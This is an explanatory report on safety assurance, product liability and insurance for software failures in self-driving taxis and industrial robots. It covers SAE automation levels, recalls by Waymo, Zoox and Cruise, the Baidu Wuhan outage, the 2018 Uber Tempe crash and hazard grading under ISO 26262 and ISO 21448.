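# Safety assurance, insurance and product liability for software failure in autonomous vehicles and industrial robots

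## The machines, the parties and the basic terms

Software controls the movements of automated vehicles and industrial robots. Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that these machines are safe enough to use, through design rules, tests, inspections and monitoring after sale. Product liability is the branch of law that determines when a maker must pay for an injury its product caused. Insurance spreads the cost of those injuries, and of many others for which nobody is legally to blame. After an accident, a court deciding whether the machine was defective and an insurer deciding who should pay both need to know how its makers designed and tested it, and what it was doing when it hit someone.

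Two invented accidents will serve as examples. In the first, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat turns right at a city junction and hits a cyclist riding straight on beside it, breaking her hip. The day before, the company that develops the driving software had sent a new version to every taxi in the fleet.

In the second, a robot arm that loads metal castings into a press stops halfway through a cycle. A technician goes through the gate into the robot's cell, the fenced area where it works, and wipes the dust off an optical sensor. Once the sensor reads clear, the control program resumes the cycle, and the arm swings round and breaks his shoulder. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists a similar accident. A service company's worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode, the sensor signalled the robot to resume,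 and the robot struck the worker. The possible causes in the manual include missing safeguards and a failure to lock off the power, but no broken parts.

### The parties

At least three businesses are involved in the taxi, though one company may fill all three roles. The vehicle maker builds the car, including its brakes and steering. The ADS developer supplies the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for a sustained period without human supervision. The operator runs the service. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's vocabulary for the field, this role covers many jobs, such as checking that each vehicle is ready, switching on the ADS, helping a car that gets stuck, dealing with the police and doing repairs. Several firms may share these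 jobs, so a lawyer who wants to sue "the operator" may first have to find out which firm did which job.

Factories split the work differently. The robot maker sells an arm with its controller, which cannot do anything useful yet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) treats the robot at this stage as partly completed machinery. The integrator builds it into a working installation, adds the gripper, sensors and fence, writes the program for the task, and is responsible for the safety of the whole installation. The employer then runs the installation and has to keep it safe. These roles can overlap too. OSHA notes that some robot makers integrate their own robots, and that an employer who does the integration takes on the integrator's duties. The employer may also rewrite the task program later, so a single installation may run the maker's controller software, the integrator's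 program and the employer's changes.

Each of these firms is likely to have its own insurers, who may still be in dispute with one another long after the injured person has received compensation.

### Who is driving at Levels 2, 3 and 4

How much responsibility moves from a human to a company depends heavily on what the company expected the human to do. SAE International classifies driving features by how they divide the work of driving between the human and the system, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the system can drive wherever a typical human could). Most of the argument about liability concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

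With a Level 2 feature engaged, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver. The feature can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch for the rest and step in at once when needed. If the car runs into a queue of traffic, people will therefore first suspect that the driver was not looking.

A Level 3 feature performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The human may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over. If the radar fails, for example, the automated driving system (ADS) alerts the human and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. The human must also respond to an evident breakdown, such as a broken suspension, even if the ADS gives no alert.

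At Level 4 the ADS itself deals with the failure. It brings the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder. Anyone on board is a passenger, who may ask for control back, though the ADS may delay handing it over. Driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles and are still confined to their ODD.

Blame tends to follow this division of labour loosely. A crash at Level 2 looks at first like ordinary careless driving, although the driver can still argue that the feature was defective. At Level 4 there is no driver to blame, but a law firm's overview in The National Law Review says the vehicle maker, the ADS provider or the remote operator could be liable. Level 3 is harder because a case can depend on a few seconds of handover, when the request may have come too late or the human may have responded too slowly. The overview says both the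 maker and the human could face claims, and that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for this reason. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* reports that the insurance industry also expects that liability will probably shift to the manufacturer or the software provider once the car no longer needs a driver's attention.

A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next, and an investigator has to establish which feature was on. The manufacturer chooses the level, and SAE International says that nobody can work it out by observing the car, because it reflects how the manufacturer meant to divide the driving between person and system. Under this scheme, a driver who ignores the road with a Level 2 feature engaged is still the driver. A court could well take more interest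 in how people use the feature and what the advertising led them to expect, and SAE International itself describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, treats a stated level and ODD as a promise to the public about what the feature can do, which is probably closer to how an injured person's lawyer would put it. The wording may also change, since ISO lists its counterpart to the SAE document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

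### Four kinds of robot

ISO's *Robotics* (2021), a standard vocabulary, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator (essentially an arm) with at least three programmable axes, used for automation in an industrial setting. It is useful to distinguish robots by what keeps people from getting hurt. The traditional caged robot works behind a fence. Its motion program can contain many errors without injuring anyone, as long as the fence holds and the arm cannot move while the gate is open.

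An arm that shares its space with people is commonly called a collaborative robot, or cobot. Software and sensors now do much of what the fence did, by limiting the arm's force or by slowing and stopping it as someone comes near, so a software error can hurt a person directly. The term "collaborative robot" is falling out of use. Packaging News' *What's in a name* quotes a statement in the 2025 edition of the main ISO robot safety standard that it does not use the term, and Manufacturing Dive explains that the revised standards use "collaborative application" instead, because an arm that is gentle on its own can be dangerous when someone fits a blade to it. The change matters for liability because it shifts attention from the firm that sold the arm to whoever chose the tool, the speed and the layout, which is usually the integrator.

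Mobile robots travel under their own control. The simplest follow markers or guidance commands along a set path. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) notes that these are also called automated guided vehicles. Others find their own way around obstacles, and some carry an arm. OSHA compares the danger to that of a vehicle, since a mobile robot can drive into a worker. Among factory machines, mobile robots pose the problem most like that of a self-driving taxi, because people and machines cross paths all day and no single area can be fenced off.

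Humanoids are robots shaped roughly like people, and those that walk must keep their balance as they move. Cutting the power, the oldest safety measure in the factory, normally makes a fixed arm safe, but a humanoid may fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall could do more harm than the danger that prompted the stop. A supplier wrote that article, but the point is basic mechanics. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* adds that autonomous mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while a humanoid's whole value lies in touching things. A study group at IEEE (2025), the electrical engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable at rest. ISO's *Robotics* standard for dynamically stable (self-balancing) industrial robots was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Until it is finished, a humanoid maker has less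 of an agreed standard to cite in court.

### Liability and insurance terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the other side owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. Under strict liability, a maker pays if a defect in its product caused the injury, however careful the maker was. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires, and courts differ on how to test for this. The cyclist could use both routes. She could argue in negligence that the developer rushed the update out without proper testing, and in strict liability that the taxi was unsafe with that update installed, whatever testing the developer did.

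Motor insurance pays for injury and damage that a vehicle causes on the road. Employers' insurance pays workers who get hurt on the job. In the United States it mostly pays regardless of fault, while British employers' liability cover pays when the employer is legally liable. Product liability insurance pays claims against a maker or supplier for harm caused by its product. Cyber insurance covers the costs of hacking and some other computer failures, such as restoring systems or dealing with stolen data, but many policies exclude bodily injury.

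Recourse, or subrogation, is an insurer's right to recover what it has paid a victim or policyholder from whoever is legally responsible. Where the law makes a motor insurer pay first, it might pay the cyclist within months and then pursue the ADS developer for years. The insurer of the technician's employer might pursue the integrator in the same way. The National Law Review forecasts that personal motor policies will shrink as automation spreads, and that product liability and cyber cover will grow in their place. One practical pressure for this change is that insurers now set motor premiums, as Axios reports, from the driver's behaviour, accidents and traffic offences, which are no guide to the software.

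### Three questions

After an accident involving an autonomous vehicle or an industrial robot, someone will ask what failed, whether that failure caused the harm, and whether the risk that remained after the makers' safety measures was acceptable. Lawyers and insurers have long experience answering these questions about a worn brake or an inattentive driver, but software makes each one harder to answer.

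Software does not wear out as a brake pad does. If an update to a fleet of driverless taxis contains an error, every taxi has that error from the moment the update arrives, but it may have no effect until a cyclist appears at a particular angle. Engineers call this a systematic failure, one built into a design or program, which recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A program can also have a performance insufficiency, which means that it runs exactly as written but is not good enough for the situation, as when it mistakes a cyclist for something else. OSHA describes something similar in factories, where a change in the process or a fault in a nearby conveyor can make a robot react unexpectedly "even if everything is working as designed and validated". SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes brief lapses of a Level 2 feature that come from the limits of its design,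 so a car using such a feature can miss a stopped lorry without a system failure under that definition.

The evidence is also hard to obtain. Axios reports that carmakers control the vehicle logs and that remote updates often change the software, so the version running at the time of an incident may no longer be in use when an insurer investigates. Factories can partly address this by monitoring checksums, as OSHA suggests. These short codes, computed from a robot's safety settings, show whether the settings have changed since the last inspection, but not whether they were right to begin with.

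In a brake case, an engineer can help establish causation by calculating how far the car would have travelled with good brakes. For the taxi, someone has to rerun the events at the junction with the old software to see whether it would have braked. That requires the recorded sensor data, both versions of the program and, in practice, the developer's help. The date of the update proves little by itself, since the new version may have changed only how the taxi picks up passengers. The robot cell accident had several causes. The program resumed when the sensor cleared, the gate did not keep the arm from starting, and the technician did not lock off the power. If any one of these had been different, he would not have been hurt. Brake cases can also have several causes, but here they involve different firms with different insurers, and each has reason to blame the others.

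There is no settled standard for how much risk is acceptable in driving software, whereas a brake pad has a minimum thickness and the law compares a human driver with a reasonably careful one. The National Law Review reports that scholars are debating whether to hold the software to the standard of a "reasonable computer driver" or to impose strict liability. The choice matters because software makes different mistakes from people. A fleet of taxis might injure fewer cyclists per mile than human drivers do and still hit one whom any human would have seen. The operator would then cite the fleet's overall record, while the cyclist's lawyer would focus on that crash. The developer cannot simply remove the risk, because a version that brakes sooner for cyclists may also brake more often for nothing, and the car behind may run into it. Robot arms involve a simpler form of this trade-off, since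 a slower arm hits less hard but makes fewer parts. The risk also changes over time, so a company's judgment at launch that it was acceptable may no longer hold for a taxi after a dozen updates, or for a robot cell after the employer has fitted a heavier gripper.

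## How software causes accidents in vehicles and robots

### Why the same failure repeats

Engineers can measure how fast brake pads wear, estimate how many will fail in a million miles, and fit a second hydraulic circuit in case the first leaks. Heat can damage the chip that stores a program, but the program itself does not change with use, so its failures are systematic.

Every copy of a program has the same faults, so some of the usual remedies do not work. A second computer running the same program will produce the same wrong answer at the same moment, so a back-up helps only if it is designed differently. Reinstalling the program does not remove the fault. Manufacturers reporting a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, must estimate the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect. For a batch of badly welded parts,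 that might be a few per cent. The robotaxi companies Waymo (owned by Alphabet) and Zoox (owned by Amazon) answered 100% for their recalls over school buses, flooded roads, construction zones and smoke.

How often a software fault shows up depends on how often the situation that triggers it occurs. Suppose a taxi's software mishandles a situation that occurs once in two million miles on average. One taxi driving 50,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 40 years, but a fleet of 4,000 would encounter it about 100 times a year. A fault can therefore stay hidden through years of small-scale service and then cause a cluster of incidents soon after the fleet grows.

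Some software failures look random even though the fault is built into the software. When two parts of a program use the same piece of memory, the result may depend on which reaches it a thousandth of a second earlier, and an investigator might rerun the program fifty times without seeing it fail. A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules, can give a different output after a slight change in the light. An expert may therefore be unable to reproduce the failure for a court.

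### Errors in code, requirements and perception

Lawyers and insurers need to identify the kind of failure, because each kind implicates different people and leaves different evidence. In a coding error, the sensor readings and the design are correct, but the program doesn't follow the design. In the robot cell where the arm broke a technician's shoulder, the design may have required two conditions before a restart, a clear sensor and a press on a reset button outside the fence. The programmer may have written "or" where the design had "and". An expert can prove this by comparing the design with the code and making the arm repeat the movement, if someone kept the version of the code that was running at the time.

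Now suppose the design never mentioned a reset button. The code matches the design and would pass any test based on it, so the fault is a missing requirement. The evidence is in earlier documents, such as the risk assessment, where somebody should have asked what happens when a person cleans the sensor. Often the evidence is that none of these documents mention it.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads looks like a case of a wrong requirement, or at least a wrong rule for responding to a hazard the software had detected. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and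 systems dating back to March 2022, so the fleet may have had this behaviour for four years. Waymo had no software fix ready. It changed its maps and kept the taxis away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, in effect shrinking the operational design domain (ODD). In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

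A performance insufficiency in a learned perception model is harder to find by reviewing documents, because engineers train the model on labelled examples instead of writing down what smoke or a cyclist looks like. The model turns camera images and laser or radar readings into a list of objects, each with a category and an estimated position. If the examples included little smoke, the model may omit a fire engine that is standing in smoke. The program has run normally, so it records no error. Finding the omission requires comparing the raw sensor data with the list. If the company keeps only the list, an outsider cannot tell what the model missed.

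On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had not been coned off. The taxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote worker guided it backwards. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It recalled all 105 of its vehicles and released an update on 15 July. The company found no other event like it, but this is weak reassurance because the fleet is small and taxis rarely pass burning buildings. A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

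Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones involved more than perception errors. In six incidents in April 2026, its taxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first fault lies in the rules for choosing between dangers and the second in perception, but Waymo's wording doesn't specify which caused which incidents. By 29 June the company had updated the software on all 3,871 vehicles to improve recognition, change the priorities, and slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone.

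Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company suspended freeway trips nationwide, and it then recalled 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The public accounts do not establish whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as the spring ones, which anyone arguing that the June update was inadequate would need to know.

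Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision involving a taxi that had been following a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a "recall" is often a public record of a repair it has already made.

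### Timing faults, bad updates and lost connections

A timing or latency fault produces the right output too late. The processor may be overloaded, or messages from one computer may queue behind others. A car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres in a second, so a half-second delay means it travels about 10 metres further before braking. In a factory, an integrator places a safety scanner far enough from a robot arm for the arm to stop before a person reaches it. If a program change adds a tenth of a second to the stopping time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second gets 16 centimetres closer before the arm stops. The evidence for a timing fault is timestamps, which are only as reliable as the agreement between the clocks in the different components. If a log records the computer's decisions but not when each reading arrived, the machine will appear to have worked properly.

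A software update can make existing code dangerous without changing that code. Waymo's taxis already had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software could now calculate that a taxi waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The taxi would then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The first known event occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

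A bad update is normally easy to identify, because the behaviour it causes starts with one software version and stops with another. Waymo's taxis, however, seem to have kept passing school buses after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, because most of the violations had happened after the company said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, is also looking into incidents in Austin in January 2026. The fix may have been incomplete, or the taxis may have been passing school buses for more than one reason. A recall report is the manufacturer's own account, and the space for the cause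 of the defect is blank in all four of these reports, so the explanation has to come from the manufacturer's description of what the car did.

A robotaxi also depends on services outside the car, such as the mobile network, the company's servers and its remote staff. If one of these becomes unavailable, every car that relies on it may react the same way at the same time. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, the Chinese internet company Baidu's service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan instead of pulling over. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and later said that nobody was injured. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next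 Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some stopping in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

The police suspected a "system failure", a term that could cover almost any cause. The Republic reported that a screen in one car showed a "driving system malfunction", while Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a recorded message that gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was more likely because so many cars had stopped together. His inference is reasonable, but a faulty command from a central server or a deliberate attack would look the same from the roadside. Each car's log can show that it lost contact or received an order to stop, but finding out why requires the records of the operator and the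 network company. The Chinese authorities suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles before the cause was fully explained, a decision that Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) links to the stoppage. The problem is not limited to Baidu, since a power cut had stopped many Waymo cars in San Francisco a few months earlier.

### Failed handover: the Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

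To find out why a driver did not take control in time, investigators need the times of the warning and the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, and preferably a video of the driver's face. They had all three after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The crash remains one of the best-documented software accidents, although the car was a prototype with a paid operator at the wheel and was much less capable than the driverless taxis of 2026.

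The car was travelling at 45 mph at night when Herzberg began walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below combines the NTSB accident report with *Blind Spot*, a short account of how the software behaved in the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The automated driving system (ADS) detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. The operator had just looked down towards her phone. |
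| 5.6 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing, to an unknown object and to a bicyclist among others. Each change reset the tracking of her movement. |
| 1.5 | Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The ADS treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The ADS now had her as a moving bicycle, determined that a collision was imminent, and dropped the steering plan. A one-second delay began. |
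| 0.2 | The delay ended. The ADS sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The changes of category did so much harm because Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions each time. A computer works out where something is going by comparing its position now with its position a moment ago, so an object that had just been reclassified as a "bicyclist" appeared to be standing still. The sensors were recording Herzberg the whole time. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have covered about seven metres in five seconds, most of the width of two lanes there.

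Uber's software also lacked a requirement to react to jaywalkers, Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation, so it did not account for pedestrians in the middle of a block. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including this one.

Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because the system raised many false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the danger, or the operator time to act, before the car braked hard. The engineers had also programmed the system not to use emergency braking just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid. A rough calculation suggests that in Tempe, full braking on a dry road from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 10 and 20 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during testing,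 without fully replacing them.

The engineers had reason to worry about false alarms. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that Zoox recalled software in 2025 over unnecessary hard braking, after two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation that found sudden braking was the most common cause of sprains and whiplash among Waymo and Zoox test drivers. The NTSB criticised Uber for relying on a single human as the safeguard. The operator was streaming a television show and looked up about one second before the impact, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before it. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the cabin recordings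 of its staff's behaviour.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. A rerun like this could settle causation in a lawsuit. But Uber was testing its own new software on an accident whose details its engineers already knew, so an opposing expert would want to test the software on similar crossings that the engineers had not seen.

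### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed the following month. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, one of the kinds of collision after which the ADS would pull over to avoid blocking traffic. Because the car had run someone over, it needed to stay where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such a case. The Wuhan taxis had the opposite problem, stopping in live lanes when pulling over would have been safer for passengers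 and other drivers. A "stable stop" is a safe fallback only if the software has correctly identified what has just happened.

Cruise held clear data on the accident, and its staff met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and other officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. The California regulator maintained that Cruise had shown it the footage only up to the first stop, and on 24 October it suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million civil penalty. It separately agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine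 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

### A robot that entered the wrong section

In July 2015 a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra car parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. She was working in one section of an automated line when a robot from the neighbouring section came in and crushed her head. In 2017 her husband sued several companies connected with the robots and the line. He argued that the robot should never have entered her section or tried to load a part into a fixture that already held one.

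Both complaints concern control logic. A program normally lets a robot arm enter a shared area only when certain signals allow it, and checks a sensor before loading a fixture. An error in the program could explain what happened, but so could a faulty sensor, a poorly designed door interlock, or power that nobody had locked off. The lawsuit alleged that the failure of one or more safety systems or devices was to blame, but didn't identify any faulty code. Nobody has publicly established that software was the cause.

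It is also unclear whether software failed in the accident described in the US workplace regulator's manual, in which a robot resumed moving after a worker cleaned a reflector. The sequence of events is clear, but the arm may have been doing exactly what its programmer intended. US makers of industrial robots do not file reports like the recall reports that NHTSA receives, so an investigator may have little beyond an inspector's account of the scene and the controller's event log. The log can show when the arm restarted, but often not which condition in the program allowed it to.

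## Safety standards and safety cases for automated vehicles

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means preventing malfunctions in electronic and software systems from causing harm. ISO introduced it in 2011, adapting a more general standard, IEC 61508. It is not law in the United States or the European Union, but a maker accused of selling a defective car will want to show that it followed the standard. The 2018 edition is still current. ISO opened a 12-week vote on a draft replacement for one part on 14 October 2026, according to the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*.

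As Schildbach explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers first describe what a function should do, without deciding how to build it. They list the ways it could malfunction and consider each malfunction in different driving situations. If the combination could hurt someone, they call it a hazardous event and rate it on three scales.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure measures how often the car is in the relevant driving situation, not how often the part fails, and runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability depends on whether an average driver could avoid the harm, and runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The sum of the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).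 If the sum is six or less, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

| Sum of the ratings | Level | Hardware target: random failures per billion hours | "Proven in use" limit: incidents per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 10 | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | ASIL A | – | 1,000 |
| 6 or less, or any zero | QM | – | – |

For each hazardous event, engineers write a safety goal, such as preventing unintended braking. Every requirement, circuit and piece of code that serves the goal inherits the goal's level, or the highest level if it serves several goals. Engineers may assign lower levels to two parts if each can meet the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent.

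For hardware, the level sets a target rate for random failures that would violate a safety goal, which at ASIL D is 10 per billion hours. A fleet of 4,000 taxis, each driving 16 hours a day, drives about 23 million hours a year, so at that rate it would have one such failure roughly every four years for each goal. Engineers must also show that the circuits detect enough of their own faults, including faults in a back-up that nobody would otherwise notice until the main part failed.

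Software has no comparable number, because it does not fail at random. ISO 26262 instead regulates how people specify, write, review and test it, with stricter methods at higher levels. If programs with different levels share a computer, all of them must meet the highest level, unless the engineers can show that the less critical ones cannot overwrite the others' memory or delay them. The programmers' tools may need checking too. An insurer can therefore infer from an ASIL D label on braking software that the developers worked to demanding methods, but not how often the software will fail.

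A company can avoid this process for a component with a good enough record in service, but at ASIL D that record can show at most one incident per billion hours. The 4,000 taxis would need more than 40 years to drive a billion hours, and their software might change every few weeks.

### Unintended full braking on a motorway

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses. One exception is *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), which covers a lorry that follows a roadworks crew along the hard shoulder of German motorways with nobody on board. Between jobs, a person drives it in normal traffic at up to 90 km/h. The team considered what would happen if a malfunction applied the brakes fully during one of these trips.

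They rated severity S2, because the people in the vehicle behind would probably be wearing seat belts and would brake by instinct, so the collision would happen at medium speed. Exposure was E4, since the lorry has to drive to every job. They rated controllability C3, assuming a vehicle 35 metres behind, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

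A rough calculation supports the C3 rating. At 90 km/h the vehicle behind travels 37.5 metres before its driver starts to brake. If the lorry brakes fully, at a plausible 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle behind hits it at about 50 km/h. A different malfunction, an unwanted switch to an automatic mode, would slow the lorry at only 4 metres per second squared, and the driver behind could stop with more than 20 metres to spare. The team rated that event C2 because many drivers follow too closely or too fast, and the result was ASIL B. If the anti-lock function failed during full braking, the wheels would lock and the lorry would slide out of its lane, so the team raised the severity to S3 and the result was ASIL D.

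### Controllability without a driver

Removing the lorry's driver would change little in this example, because the person in the vehicle behind has to avoid the collision. It would matter much more for other malfunctions. Stolte and colleagues gave unintended acceleration the highest ratings for severity and exposure but rated controllability C0, because the lorry's driver would have time to brake. A zero on any scale means QM, so the hazard needed no special safety measures. With no driver and nothing else to apply the brakes, controllability would be C3 and the same malfunction would need ASIL D.

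The same problem affects pedestrian detection. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a machine-learning component in an emergency braking system, treats a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That reasoning does not apply to a driverless taxi, where nobody can brake if the system misses a pedestrian.

Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general for vehicles at Level 3 and above, which would give most safety goals a high integrity level. But other road users can sometimes avoid the harm. On the hard shoulder the unmanned lorry goes no faster than 12 km/h, and Stolte and colleagues rated a failure to stop for an obstacle as QM, partly because people could step aside. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which adapts their method to a vehicle depot, separates speeds below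 10 mph from higher ones, and areas with restricted access from areas where people may walk freely. A narrow operational design domain (ODD) can thus provide some of the risk reduction that ISO 26262 expects from a driver, as long as the vehicle stays inside it.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two substitutes for the driver's reaction. "Transferability" is how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a fallback system and reach a stable stop in the time available. "Predictability" is how well the people around the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. The paper also proposes comparing the fallback the vehicle was designed to perform with the one that testing supports in a particular place, since a vehicle designed to pull over may find the shoulder blocked. The scheme is offered to standards bodies as a supplement.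 Its lead authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck.

All of these ratings depend heavily on judgement. Stolte and colleagues based severity and controllability entirely on expert opinion, and a change of one step on either scale moves the hazard up or down a level. They also lowered the rating of one safety goal by changing the design. The goal of keeping the lorry inside the hard shoulder markings was first rated ASIL D, which would have applied to the cameras and the control software. The team added a separate limit on the steering angle, which took over the ASIL D rating, and the original goal fell to ASIL B. This is sound engineering if the limiter works. An expert challenging a company's analysis could usefully start with its reasons for each rating, especially where a lower one saved money.

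### ISO 21448 and scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, or departures from what the designers intended. The one-second braking delay in Uber's test car was deliberate, so an analysis limited to malfunctions could have missed it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that engineers using ISO 26262 treat hazards one at a time and need not assess the vehicle's overall risk. Schildbach points to an assumption from conventional cars, that a system can make the vehicle safe by switching itself off when it detects a fault. That does not hold for a driverless taxi in moving traffic. The standard also defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers this a low bar and compares it to food that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible.

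ISO wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are not good enough, a subject the industry calls "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers gaps in the specification and performance insufficiencies. A second edition is at an early stage. Its project entry, ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and the work of remote operators but excludes deliberate abuse and cybersecurity, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. The line between misuse and abuse matters most at Level 2. A driver who stops watching the road is probably committing foreseeable misuse, while one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the car is closer to abuse.

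Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they test the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and then the whole vehicle, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot write tests for unknown hazardous scenarios, called "Area 3" in ISO's draft of the standard, so they have to look for them, for example by driving in varied conditions and simulating unusual combinations. They then have to argue that the scenarios they have not found are rare enough.

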